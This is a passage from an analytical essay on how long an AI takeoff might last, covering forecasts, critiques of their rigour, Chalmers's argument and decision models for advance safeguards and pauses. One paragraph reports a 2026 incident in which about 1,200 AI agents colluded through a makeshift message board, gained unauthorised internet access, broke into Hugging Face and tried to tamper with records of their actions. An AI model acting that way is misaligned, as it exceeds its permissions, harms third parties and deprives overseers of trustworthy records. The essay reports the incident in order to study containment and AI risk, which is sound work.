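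The new dates imply a minimum probability that the interval is short, though they don't give its length directly and subtracting one median from another would not produce a reliable estimate. A TED-AI would be at least as good as the best humans at AI research, so it should not arrive before a SAR. If it arrives before 2028, both milestones fall within the 14 months after the update. The forecasts therefore imply at least a 35–65% chance that the interval is less than 14 months. This interval runs from superhuman AI research to roughly human-expert level at everything, and does not include the further rise to superintelligence.

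### What the miss shows

Outcomes given a 4% chance should happen about one time in 25, so a single miss does not refute the model. METR's estimate could also be too high. At the low end of its range, the overall pace would be only 1.3 times the old one. If AI still accounted for 80% of that acceleration, its own multiplier would be about 1.2, and there would be little to explain. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up between 1.15 and 1.3 this year.

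If METR is roughly right, though, the miss is a bad sign for forecasts of the interval. The multiplier in November 2026 was comparatively easy to predict. It concerned existing companies and was less than three months away, and the forecasters already had surveys and benchmark trends to work from. *AI 2027* needed multipliers of 25, 250 and 2,000 for AI systems that don't exist. Errors in those could be much larger, and the interval is inversely proportional to the multipliers, so halving them all would double the length of takeoff.

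The revisions also didn't get steadily more accurate. In December 2025, the group had pushed its median date for the superhuman coder back by about five years. About two of those years came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before that point. This change was partly justified, because the old model had left out the fact that new ideas get harder to find. But if METR's figure holds up, the new model's estimate of the early speedup was too low.

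It is less clear whether the interval should become shorter or longer. Earlier help from AI brings the starting milestone forward, but it may also use up some easy improvements before the interval begins. In the December 2025 model, early dates and short takeoffs tend to occur together. Among simulations that reached a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% accelerated faster afterwards than the *AI 2027* forecast did, compared with 17% of all simulations. Within this model, then, a surprisingly large speed-up in 2026 is evidence for a short interval. Kokotajlo doubted the connection even at the time. He thought a late start could make takeoff extremely fast, because companies would have accumulated far more computing power by then.

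### Other views in late 2026

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, changed his mind over roughly the same months. He had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best humans at AI research within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027.

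Patel calls the later milestone superintelligence, but it is close to a TED-AI and falls well short of the AI Futures Project's definition of superintelligence. He says it would come soon after AI research is automated, which would compress a great deal of progress into one year. His 2030 date falls around the start of takeoff as Bostrom defines it, not the end.

Patel's main argument is an analogy with mathematics, where AI has solved famous problems without showing much ability to come up with deep questions or open up new fields. He thinks the same abilities will accomplish more in AI research, because AI companies mostly want methods that work, while mathematicians also want new concepts. This is better evidence for an early start than for a short interval, because a company has to use computing power to find out whether a method works at scale, while checking a proof usually takes little.

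Christiano's current warnings also concern dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Christiano now expects very rapid progress soon, thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months, and wants developers to pause. That forecast is about when control might be lost, which could happen before or after AI meets any particular definition of superintelligence. Cotra, who now works at METR, made a claim closer to an interval. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes her as saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. She qualified the claim with "naively" and also called for far more and better evidence.

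Mowshowitz puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if, without a deliberate slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He warns that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can greatly change when milestones arrive, and thinks some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a possibility.

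According to Mother Jones, even within the AI safety community most people think the extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months. The magazine also quotes a sceptic of the intelligence explosion who says METR's report is "missing too much", a fair complaint given how much Anthropic redacted. Most sceptics have not offered an interval of their own. Naam, for instance, argues that the feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself. That would rule out a takeoff driven by software alone at present, but it leaves open how long one driven by new hardware would last.

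Surveys and prediction markets mostly ask about dates. The AI Futures Project reported that an aggregate of forecasts from the prediction platforms Metaculus and Manifold gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030, as of the end of 2025. In a 2025 pilot study, METR asked a small group of AI experts and experienced forecasters how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast within a few years. That is closer to the relevant question, though even a correct answer would give a speed rather than a duration. Both the experts and the forecasters thought such an acceleration was less likely than not.

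### Do the models dress up guesses as evidence?

A critic who had read the Forethought paper twice complained, in a long exchange on a web forum, that its apparent rigour was out of proportion to the evidence. The paper ran to 40 pages, with simulations and an economic growth model, but several of its most important inputs were people's guesses. For the initial speed-up, half of the inputs came from five employees of AI companies.

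The critic challenged the paper most forcefully on the limits of software, where it estimated that fundamental improvements to the brain's way of learning might be worth a factor of 3 to 30. The critic asked why the factor could not be 300, or three million. Known physical limits hardly constrain the answer. Yet this input largely determines how far an explosion can go, and a reader who saw only the final probabilities would probably overestimate the evidence behind them.

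One of the paper's authors accepted much of this. He agreed that the range for the limits should have been much wider, promised to add warnings about guesswork, and removed the word "exactly" from a description of what the paper forecast. But he rejected the idea that the model was too complicated, because its core is four lines of code and most of the length came from estimating each input in several ways. He asked whether leaving out the details would have made the predictions any better.

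The critic worried mainly about how readers would take the numbers, and the author's question doesn't address that. A median of "about one year" is easy to quote, and people rarely quote the range with it. In the *AI 2027* forecast, the 80% range for the step from superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher runs from two weeks to 56 years. With a range that wide, the median of about four months mostly reflects where the forecasters centred their guesses.

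In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer to the *AI 2027* takeoff forecast saying that it "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". They said they had no alternative because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively. The AI Futures Project likewise warns that only some of its inputs are based on data and invites readers to change the rest on its website.

The best reason to make guesses explicit is that other people can then find the mistakes in them. Because the *AI 2027* forecast states its inputs, readers can see that changing one guess from five years to ten roughly triples the length of a step. The group later found and fixed an error in how its timelines model handled diminishing returns. Kokotajlo published a full distribution in August 2026, so readers could see in November that he had given a probability of less than 4% to what METR then reported,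 whereas someone who had said only that takeoff would probably be fast could have claimed to be right.

This kind of correction works best for inputs that researchers can observe before takeoff, such as the present speed-up or the growth in computing power. No one can check the multipliers of 250 and 2,000 until superintelligent AI researchers exist, and superintelligence would then be about two months away, according to the same forecast.

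## Reasoning that does not depend on the length of the interval

Governments and AI companies will have to make many decisions before anyone can narrow these ranges. Some of those decisions are the same whether takeoff lasts weeks or years. A conclusion is interval-independent if it holds for every interval length within a stated range. For example, "we need an emergency plan before takeoff begins" may hold for every length from one week to ten years, but "we can write the plan once takeoff has begun" holds only for the longer ones.

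A conclusion that does not depend on how long takeoff lasts can still depend on when it begins. Suppose that a safeguard takes five years to build and that takeoff will last between a week and a year. Builders who want to finish before takeoff ends have to start at least four years before it begins, whatever its exact length. But whether they should start this year depends on the date, because they are already late if takeoff begins next year but can wait if it begins in 2050.

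The date a takeoff starts also affects how ready the world is for it. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* argues that a later start would give current AI time to spread through the economy, where it could improve government decision-making, for example. The essay concedes that wider access also brings risks, such as helping more people develop bioweapons. Two takeoffs of the same length could therefore go very differently if one began in 2027 and the other in 2040.

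### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), separated the question of whether superintelligence will follow human-level AI from the question of how soon. He used "AI" for systems at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for systems more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for systems as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument runs roughly as follows:

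1. There will be AI before long.
2. Once there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention. Chalmers wrote that precise values for the time phrases are "not too important". He read "before long" as within centuries and "soon after" as within decades, though he thought "within years" would also be reasonable for the later steps.

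Chalmers's case for the third premise builds on Good's argument. Suppose that the first AI+ is more intelligent than its creator by some amount, δ, and that every system can design a successor that is better by at least δ. After enough steps, the result is AI++. Like Good's argument, this doesn't imply any particular duration. Chalmers points out that the conclusion leaves out "soon after", and that restoring it requires a further premise. He suggests the premise that AI+ would run on much faster hardware than the human brain. Someone could reject this premise and still accept that superintelligence will follow.

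The argument doesn't depend on speed, but it could still be unsound. Its most important assumption is that more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing intelligent systems, and Chalmers accepts that this could fail. If a 10% gain led to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, the total gain would never exceed about 21%, however long the process continued.

In *When Is “Soon”?*, Hanson criticised Chalmers's loose time limits. He wrote that Chalmers seemed inspired by Yudkowsky's scenario, in which a machine in a basement becomes powerful enough over a weekend to take over the world, but tried to appear more general by talking only about what would happen "within centuries". Hanson also argued that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to matter, since rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually lead to AI++ anyway.

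In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answered that Hanson had ignored the time limit. IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade, which would add 90 points in 300 years, far less than the difference between a human and a mouse. This is a good answer, but it shows that the argument depends partly on time, since the conclusion would be of little interest if superintelligence could take any number of millennia. Within a limit of centuries, the exact length does not affect whether the conclusion is true.

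### Conclusions that hold at any speed

A misaligned superintelligence, meaning one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, would be dangerous however quickly it arrived. The danger comes from its goals and capabilities, so a system that took ten years to develop could do as much harm as one that took a week. But the probability of misalignment may still depend on the interval, because developers with ten years would have more time to find and fix the problem.

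Other arguments for worrying about AI do depend on speed. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* (x-risk means existential risk) says that people need time to notice problems, understand them and choose a response. If events move too fast, people lose control of the outcome even if no AI system is trying to take control. Evidence for a takeoff lasting decades would weaken this argument, but it wouldn't make a misaligned superintelligence any less dangerous.

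Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the two kinds of danger mathematically. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the period from an Automated Coder to a TED-AI, two of the AI Futures Project's milestones. "State hazard" is the monthly danger of having a given AI system in operation. "Step hazard" is the danger of advancing to a more capable system, whose properties nobody knows yet. Without any safety research, the total hazard is

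H = ∫ h(F) t′(F) dF + ∫ k(F) dF, taken from F = 0 to F = 1.

Here F is capability, which rises from 0 at the first milestone to 1 at the second, and t′(F) is the time spent per unit of capability. The function h is the state hazard per month, and k is the step hazard per unit of capability. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Only the state-hazard term contains time, so the step-hazard term is the same for every length of takeoff.

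For illustration, suppose that step hazard adds up to 0.7 and state hazard averages 0.01 a month. A one-month takeoff then carries a 51% chance of catastrophe, and a ten-year takeoff carries an 85% chance. The slower takeoff is riskier here because the world spends longer with dangerous AI and nobody uses the time to make it safer. In Gan's full model, safety research reduces both kinds of hazard, so extra time can help.

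The step-hazard term is independent of speed only because Gan assumes that a step is equally dangerous however quickly developers take it. If rushing makes each step more dangerous, a short takeoff could be worse than this calculation suggests.

### Comparing the interval with response time

AI Impacts compares the problem of takeoff speed to stopping a car. A car travels some distance before the driver reacts and more while it brakes, so perfect brakes don't help if the driver has no time to use them. The response time for a safeguard, R, likewise includes the time people take to notice a danger, agree on what to do and build the safeguard. If the interval may be shorter than R, people can't count on building the safeguard after takeoff has begun.

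Chan and colleagues base their policy proposals mainly on this reasoning, without claiming to know how long an intelligence explosion would last. They argue that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish and that normal policymaking would be too slow, so governments should make preparations in advance and activate them as evidence comes in.

The following numbers, which are purely illustrative, show how to decide whether preparing is worthwhile. Suppose that people need six months to recognise the danger and agree on a response, and another 18 months to build the safeguard, so R is two years. Preparing in advance costs 1 unit. Being unprepared in a takeoff shorter than two years costs 100 units. In a longer takeoff, being unprepared costs nothing. If p is the probability that the interval is shorter than two years, the expected loss from not preparing is 100p,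 and preparing pays when

100p > 1, or p > 1%.

Preparing is worthwhile when p is greater than the cost of preparing divided by the loss it prevents. This calculation requires only one probability, not the whole distribution. One forecaster might expect takeoff to last one year and another eight years, but both should prepare if even the second sees a 5% chance that it will last less than two years. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year of the Automated Coder. Even if that figure were ten times too high, preparing would be worthwhile in this example.

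The threshold depends on the assumptions, and doubles to 2% if the safeguard prevents only half of the loss. It applies to the overall probability of a short takeoff, which takes into account the chance that no takeoff happens. If the chance of a takeoff is only one in five, a 1% overall probability requires a 5% chance that a takeoff would be short if it happened.

The example also assumes that people can avoid the cost of the safeguard if takeoff is long. If they would need the safeguard in a long takeoff too, waiting only postpones the cost. Preparing early is then worthwhile at almost any probability of a short takeoff, unless waiting has other benefits, such as letting people build a better safeguard once they know more.

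### Measuring safety progress against capability progress

AI may also help people respond faster, as AI Impacts notes among the counterarguments to its own case. The outcome then depends on how fast safety improves relative to capability. Suppose the necessary safety work would take 24 months at today's pace and takeoff would take 36. If AI makes both 12 times as fast, the safety work takes two months and takeoff takes three. In both cases, the safety work takes two-thirds of the time available.

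This works only if AI speeds up all the necessary safety work. If half of it still takes as long as before, perhaps because officials must deliberate or factories must be built, the safety work takes 13 months and finishes 10 months after takeoff ends.

Chan and colleagues think such a mismatch is likely in some fields. AI could speed up the design of viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make vaccines, distribute them and give them to one person at a time. In cybersecurity, attack and defence are both largely digital and might keep pace, although defenders may have to wait for their own organisations to act.

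Gan uses a similar comparison to test whether a regulator can promise to limit both risk and delay. His scenario uses the AI Futures Project's judgements rather than measurements. In it, a takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rival would take about a year to catch up with a leader that stopped, so the regulator can allow 12 months of delay, which would extend the takeoff to 30 months.

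To meet the scenario's risk limit, safety research must make the final AI system about 57 times less dangerous, which means halving the danger almost six times. Even if the lab devotes all its computing power to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of 17.2 months. This fits into 30 months, but wouldn't if safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes. The regulator therefore only needs to know that safety research will be at least that productive.

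Gan reran the scenario with a 36-month takeoff. The lab now had 48 months instead of 30, but the minimum productivity fell only from 57% to 50% of the assumed level. The drop was small partly because he kept the chance of catastrophe at full speed at 75%, even though a longer takeoff gives the lab more time for its usual safety research. To keep the risk that high, he had to assume the final system was more than three times as dangerous before any safety work. If the danger and the risk limit had stayed the same, the minimum would have fallen to about 36%.

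When Gan doubled the length of the takeoff, all but one of his main comparisons kept their direction. This is evidence that his conclusions don't depend on a takeoff of exactly 18 months, but it doesn't show that they would hold for a much shorter or longer one, such as three weeks or ten years.

### Which decisions survive

The table compares five decisions under two very different takeoffs. The last column gives the part of each decision that makes sense in both.

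| Decision | Takeoff of three weeks | Takeoff of ten years | What holds for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build safeguards in advance | Essential, since there is no time to build them later | Useful, though many could wait | Start on safeguards that are cheap relative to the harm they prevent |
| Rely on learning from AI systems deployed during takeoff | Hardly possible | Possible many times over | Learn as much as possible from systems deployed before takeoff |
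| Wait until takeoff to pass laws | Too late | Feasible | Pass laws beforehand that take effect when AI reaches a stated level of capability |
| Wait until takeoff to negotiate international agreements | Too late | Feasible | Start talks and develop ways to verify compliance now |
| Pause development for a year | Makes takeoff about 18 times as long | Makes takeoff 10% longer | Prepare the ability to pause, and decide on timing and length later |

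Chan and colleagues propose advance safeguards, including emergency plans, isolated networks for testing AI researchers, and procedures that would let data centres pause particular AI research workloads. A government can prepare many of these and then revise the plans or leave them unused if takeoff turns out to be slow.

Learning from deployed systems depends much more on the length of the interval. AI Impacts quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who worries that there may be little time between the first serious warning signs and the arrival of highly capable AI. Researchers would have little chance to learn from those warnings. Over a decade, they could find problems in one generation of AI systems, fix them, and check the fixes in the next, but in three weeks they would have to rely on what they already knew.

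Developers can already learn a lot from the failures of current AI systems. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which OpenAI asked roughly 1,200 AI agents to complete cybersecurity tests separately. The agents instead coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Developers can use incidents like this to improve containment before takeoff, but they can't be sure that later systems will fail in the same ways.

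Even a law passed in advance may work differently in short and long takeoffs. The AI Futures Project has suggested limiting each company's existential risk to, for example, 1% a month. A company that stayed exactly at that limit would have a total risk of about 1% in a one-month takeoff, 16% in 18 months and 70% in ten years. Gan points out that a limit on cumulative risk would restrict the total directly. It would therefore give the same protection in a takeoff of any length, if regulators could measure the risk.

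Only one comparison changed direction in Gan's longer takeoff, and it also involves a monthly limit. If safety research is half as productive as he assumes, the limit raises the chance of catastrophe by 6.6 percentage points in the 18-month takeoff but lowers it by 0.3 points in the 36-month one. Under the limit, the lab spends more months developing AI, and each month adds some risk.

The length of the interval also affects countries' incentives to sign international agreements. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its nearest rival. A leader that expected a three-week takeoff might hope to finish before its rival had begun, while one that expected a ten-year takeoff would have good reason to worry about losing its lead. Research on how to verify an agreement would be useful in either case. Chan and colleagues also recommend sharing information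 about incidents and running war games, neither of which requires countries to agree on how long takeoff will last.

Whether to pause is a harder question. Gan derives a test for a short pause, assuming that afterwards the lab continues at the pace it would have followed anyway. The amount of cumulative hazard that each month of pausing prevents is

v = mA − w.

Here A is the hazard still to come, m is the fraction by which a month of safety research reduces it, and w is the hazard of running the current AI system for another month. Pausing reduces risk when v is positive. At the start of Gan's 18-month takeoff, A is 1.386, m is 0.086 and w is about 0.002, so v is about 0.117. From about month 16, v is negative because the existing system is already very dangerous and little future risk is left to prevent.

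The interval doesn't appear in this formula, so the test applies to takeoffs of any length. But someone using it must estimate the danger that remains and how quickly safety research can reduce it, which may be no easier than estimating the interval.

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it. If so, it also matters which part of takeoff people slow down. In Gan's scenario, time early in takeoff is usually worth more than time near the end. A one-year pause with extra safety research works best if it starts immediately, in both the 18-month and the 36-month takeoffs. If half of what researchers learn becomes useless as AI advances, the best start moves to month 2 of the shorter takeoff and month 21 of the longer one. But waiting until then lowers the chance of catastrophe by only about one percentage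 point or less, compared with starting immediately.

A pause can also change how long takeoff lasts. Gan cites the AI Futures Project's warning that computing power left unused during an international agreement could make takeoff very fast once the agreement ended. People planning a pause should therefore not assume that takeoff would resume at its old pace.

### The range is an assumption too

One objection is that a claim said to hold "from one week to ten years" already assumes a good deal about takeoff. Two participants in an online discussion disagreed about whether the classic arguments for AI risk make the same assumption. One said they do, but thought that the difference between a week and a year hardly affected the basic case for danger, although a year would allow some extra ways to reduce the risk. The other thought that the classic arguments had typically assumed a fast takeoff,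 and that this was an important part of them.

They disagreed partly about what "fast" means. If it means less than ten years, both could accept that the classic arguments assume a fast takeoff. But a conclusion that holds for any interval within one range can fail outside it. If AI spent fifty years around human level, people might have enough time to solve problems that they couldn't solve in five.

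Introductions to AI risk often also assume an upper limit on how long a takeoff would last. AISafety.info, an educational website, says that nobody knows how long superintelligence would take to follow human-level AI, but that even the more gradual scenarios under discussion take years, not centuries. This describes only the scenarios people are discussing and doesn't rule out a longer takeoff.

The upper limit matters less for the response-time test, which depends only on the probability that the interval is shorter than R. Raising the limit from ten years to two hundred makes no difference unless it changes that probability. The lower limit can matter more. If takeoff might last only an hour, a plan that requires officials to meet could fail even if they had prepared it years earlier.

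### Where the probability comes from

The response-time test may also seem to reintroduce the plausibility arguments. If those arguments can't establish a duration, it is unclear how they could establish that a short takeoff has at least a 1% chance. Showing that a mechanism exists proves that the probability is above zero, but it could still be below 1%.

This is a serious objection, but it applies to both sides. Someone who refuses to prepare because takeoff will be slow must believe that the chance of a short one is below 1%. That confidence would require strong evidence of something that makes takeoff last at least two years, such as a step that nobody can skip or shorten. The published estimates of bottlenecks are too uncertain to provide that evidence. Uncertainty about the interval is therefore a reason to prepare when the threshold is this low.

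The same uncertainty makes the decision much harder when preparing is expensive. If preparing costs 30 units instead of 1, the threshold rises to 30%, and reasonable forecasters' estimates fall on both sides of it. If the possible loss is a million times the cost, the threshold is one in a million. Nobody can estimate probabilities that small for an event like this, and the test would justify preparing for almost any imaginable disaster. AI Impacts mentions a related counterargument that worries about speed seem to apply to many technologies and may not identify the dangerous ones.

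One way to avoid this problem is to keep the response in proportion to the evidence. Chalmers wrote in his reply that if there is even a 1% chance of an intelligence explosion within a century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it. That would leave thousands to work on the internet and millions on the environment. A small probability can justify this kind of research without justifying a worldwide halt to AI development.

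### Preparing for every speed can be costly

The cost of preparing may depend on the interval. Suppose an emergency system costs 1 unit to set up and 0.5 units a year to maintain until takeoff is over. If takeoff lasts three weeks, the total is barely more than 1 unit, but if it lasts ten years, the total is 6. Safeguards may also become outdated, since people who prepare early have to guess what later AI systems will be like.

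In a much larger example from Gan's model, a lab spends a year using all its computing power for safety research and then follows its original development path a year late. During development, it puts all its spare computing power into safety, so customers get nothing until takeoff ends. At the lowest productivity that still meets the risk limit, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8% in the 18-month takeoff and 7% in the 36-month one, so the policy's benefit barely depends on the interval. But customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services in the shorter takeoff and 43% in the longer one.

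Preparation also carries political risks. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse poorly designed powers to slow down AI research, for example by restricting every company except one it favoured. It might hold those powers for years before takeoff began. Slowing research would also delay medical treatments and other benefits. Anyone using the response-time test should weigh these drawbacks, though they don't make preparation a mistake.

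A plan that works only at one speed can be better than a plan that works at every speed. A commenter on a web forum gave an example with an 80% chance of a slow takeoff. Strategy A succeeds half the time if takeoff is slow and never if it is fast, while strategy B succeeds 5% of the time at any speed. A has a 40% chance of success overall, eight times that of B. With these success rates, A is better whenever the chance of a slow takeoff is above 10%.

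Combining the two would be better still. If people can pursue both without weakening either, and the two succeed or fail independently, the overall chance of success is 43%. Mowshowitz recommends something similar for uncertainty about dates. He thinks a plan is bad if it presumes that superintelligence will not arrive in 2027, or if it presumes that the crucial events will happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they take longer. A plan for takeoff should likewise include something that works if there are only weeks to act, and a way to use the extra time if there are years.

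### What knowing the interval would still add

Better estimates of the interval would still be useful, especially for expensive decisions. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a short takeoff, being unprepared for one costs 100 units, and a long takeoff requires no preparation. If preparing costs 1 unit, people should prepare. Knowing the interval in advance would let them prepare only when takeoff will be short, which would reduce the average cost from 1 unit to 0.3, so the knowledge would be worth 0.7 units.

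If preparing costs 30 units, the expected cost is 30 whether or not people prepare. If they knew the interval, they would again prepare only for a short takeoff, and the expected cost would fall to 9. Knowing the interval is now worth 21 units, thirty times as much as before. A government can therefore write an emergency plan without a good estimate of the interval, but an estimate would be much more useful before it decides on a long and costly pause.
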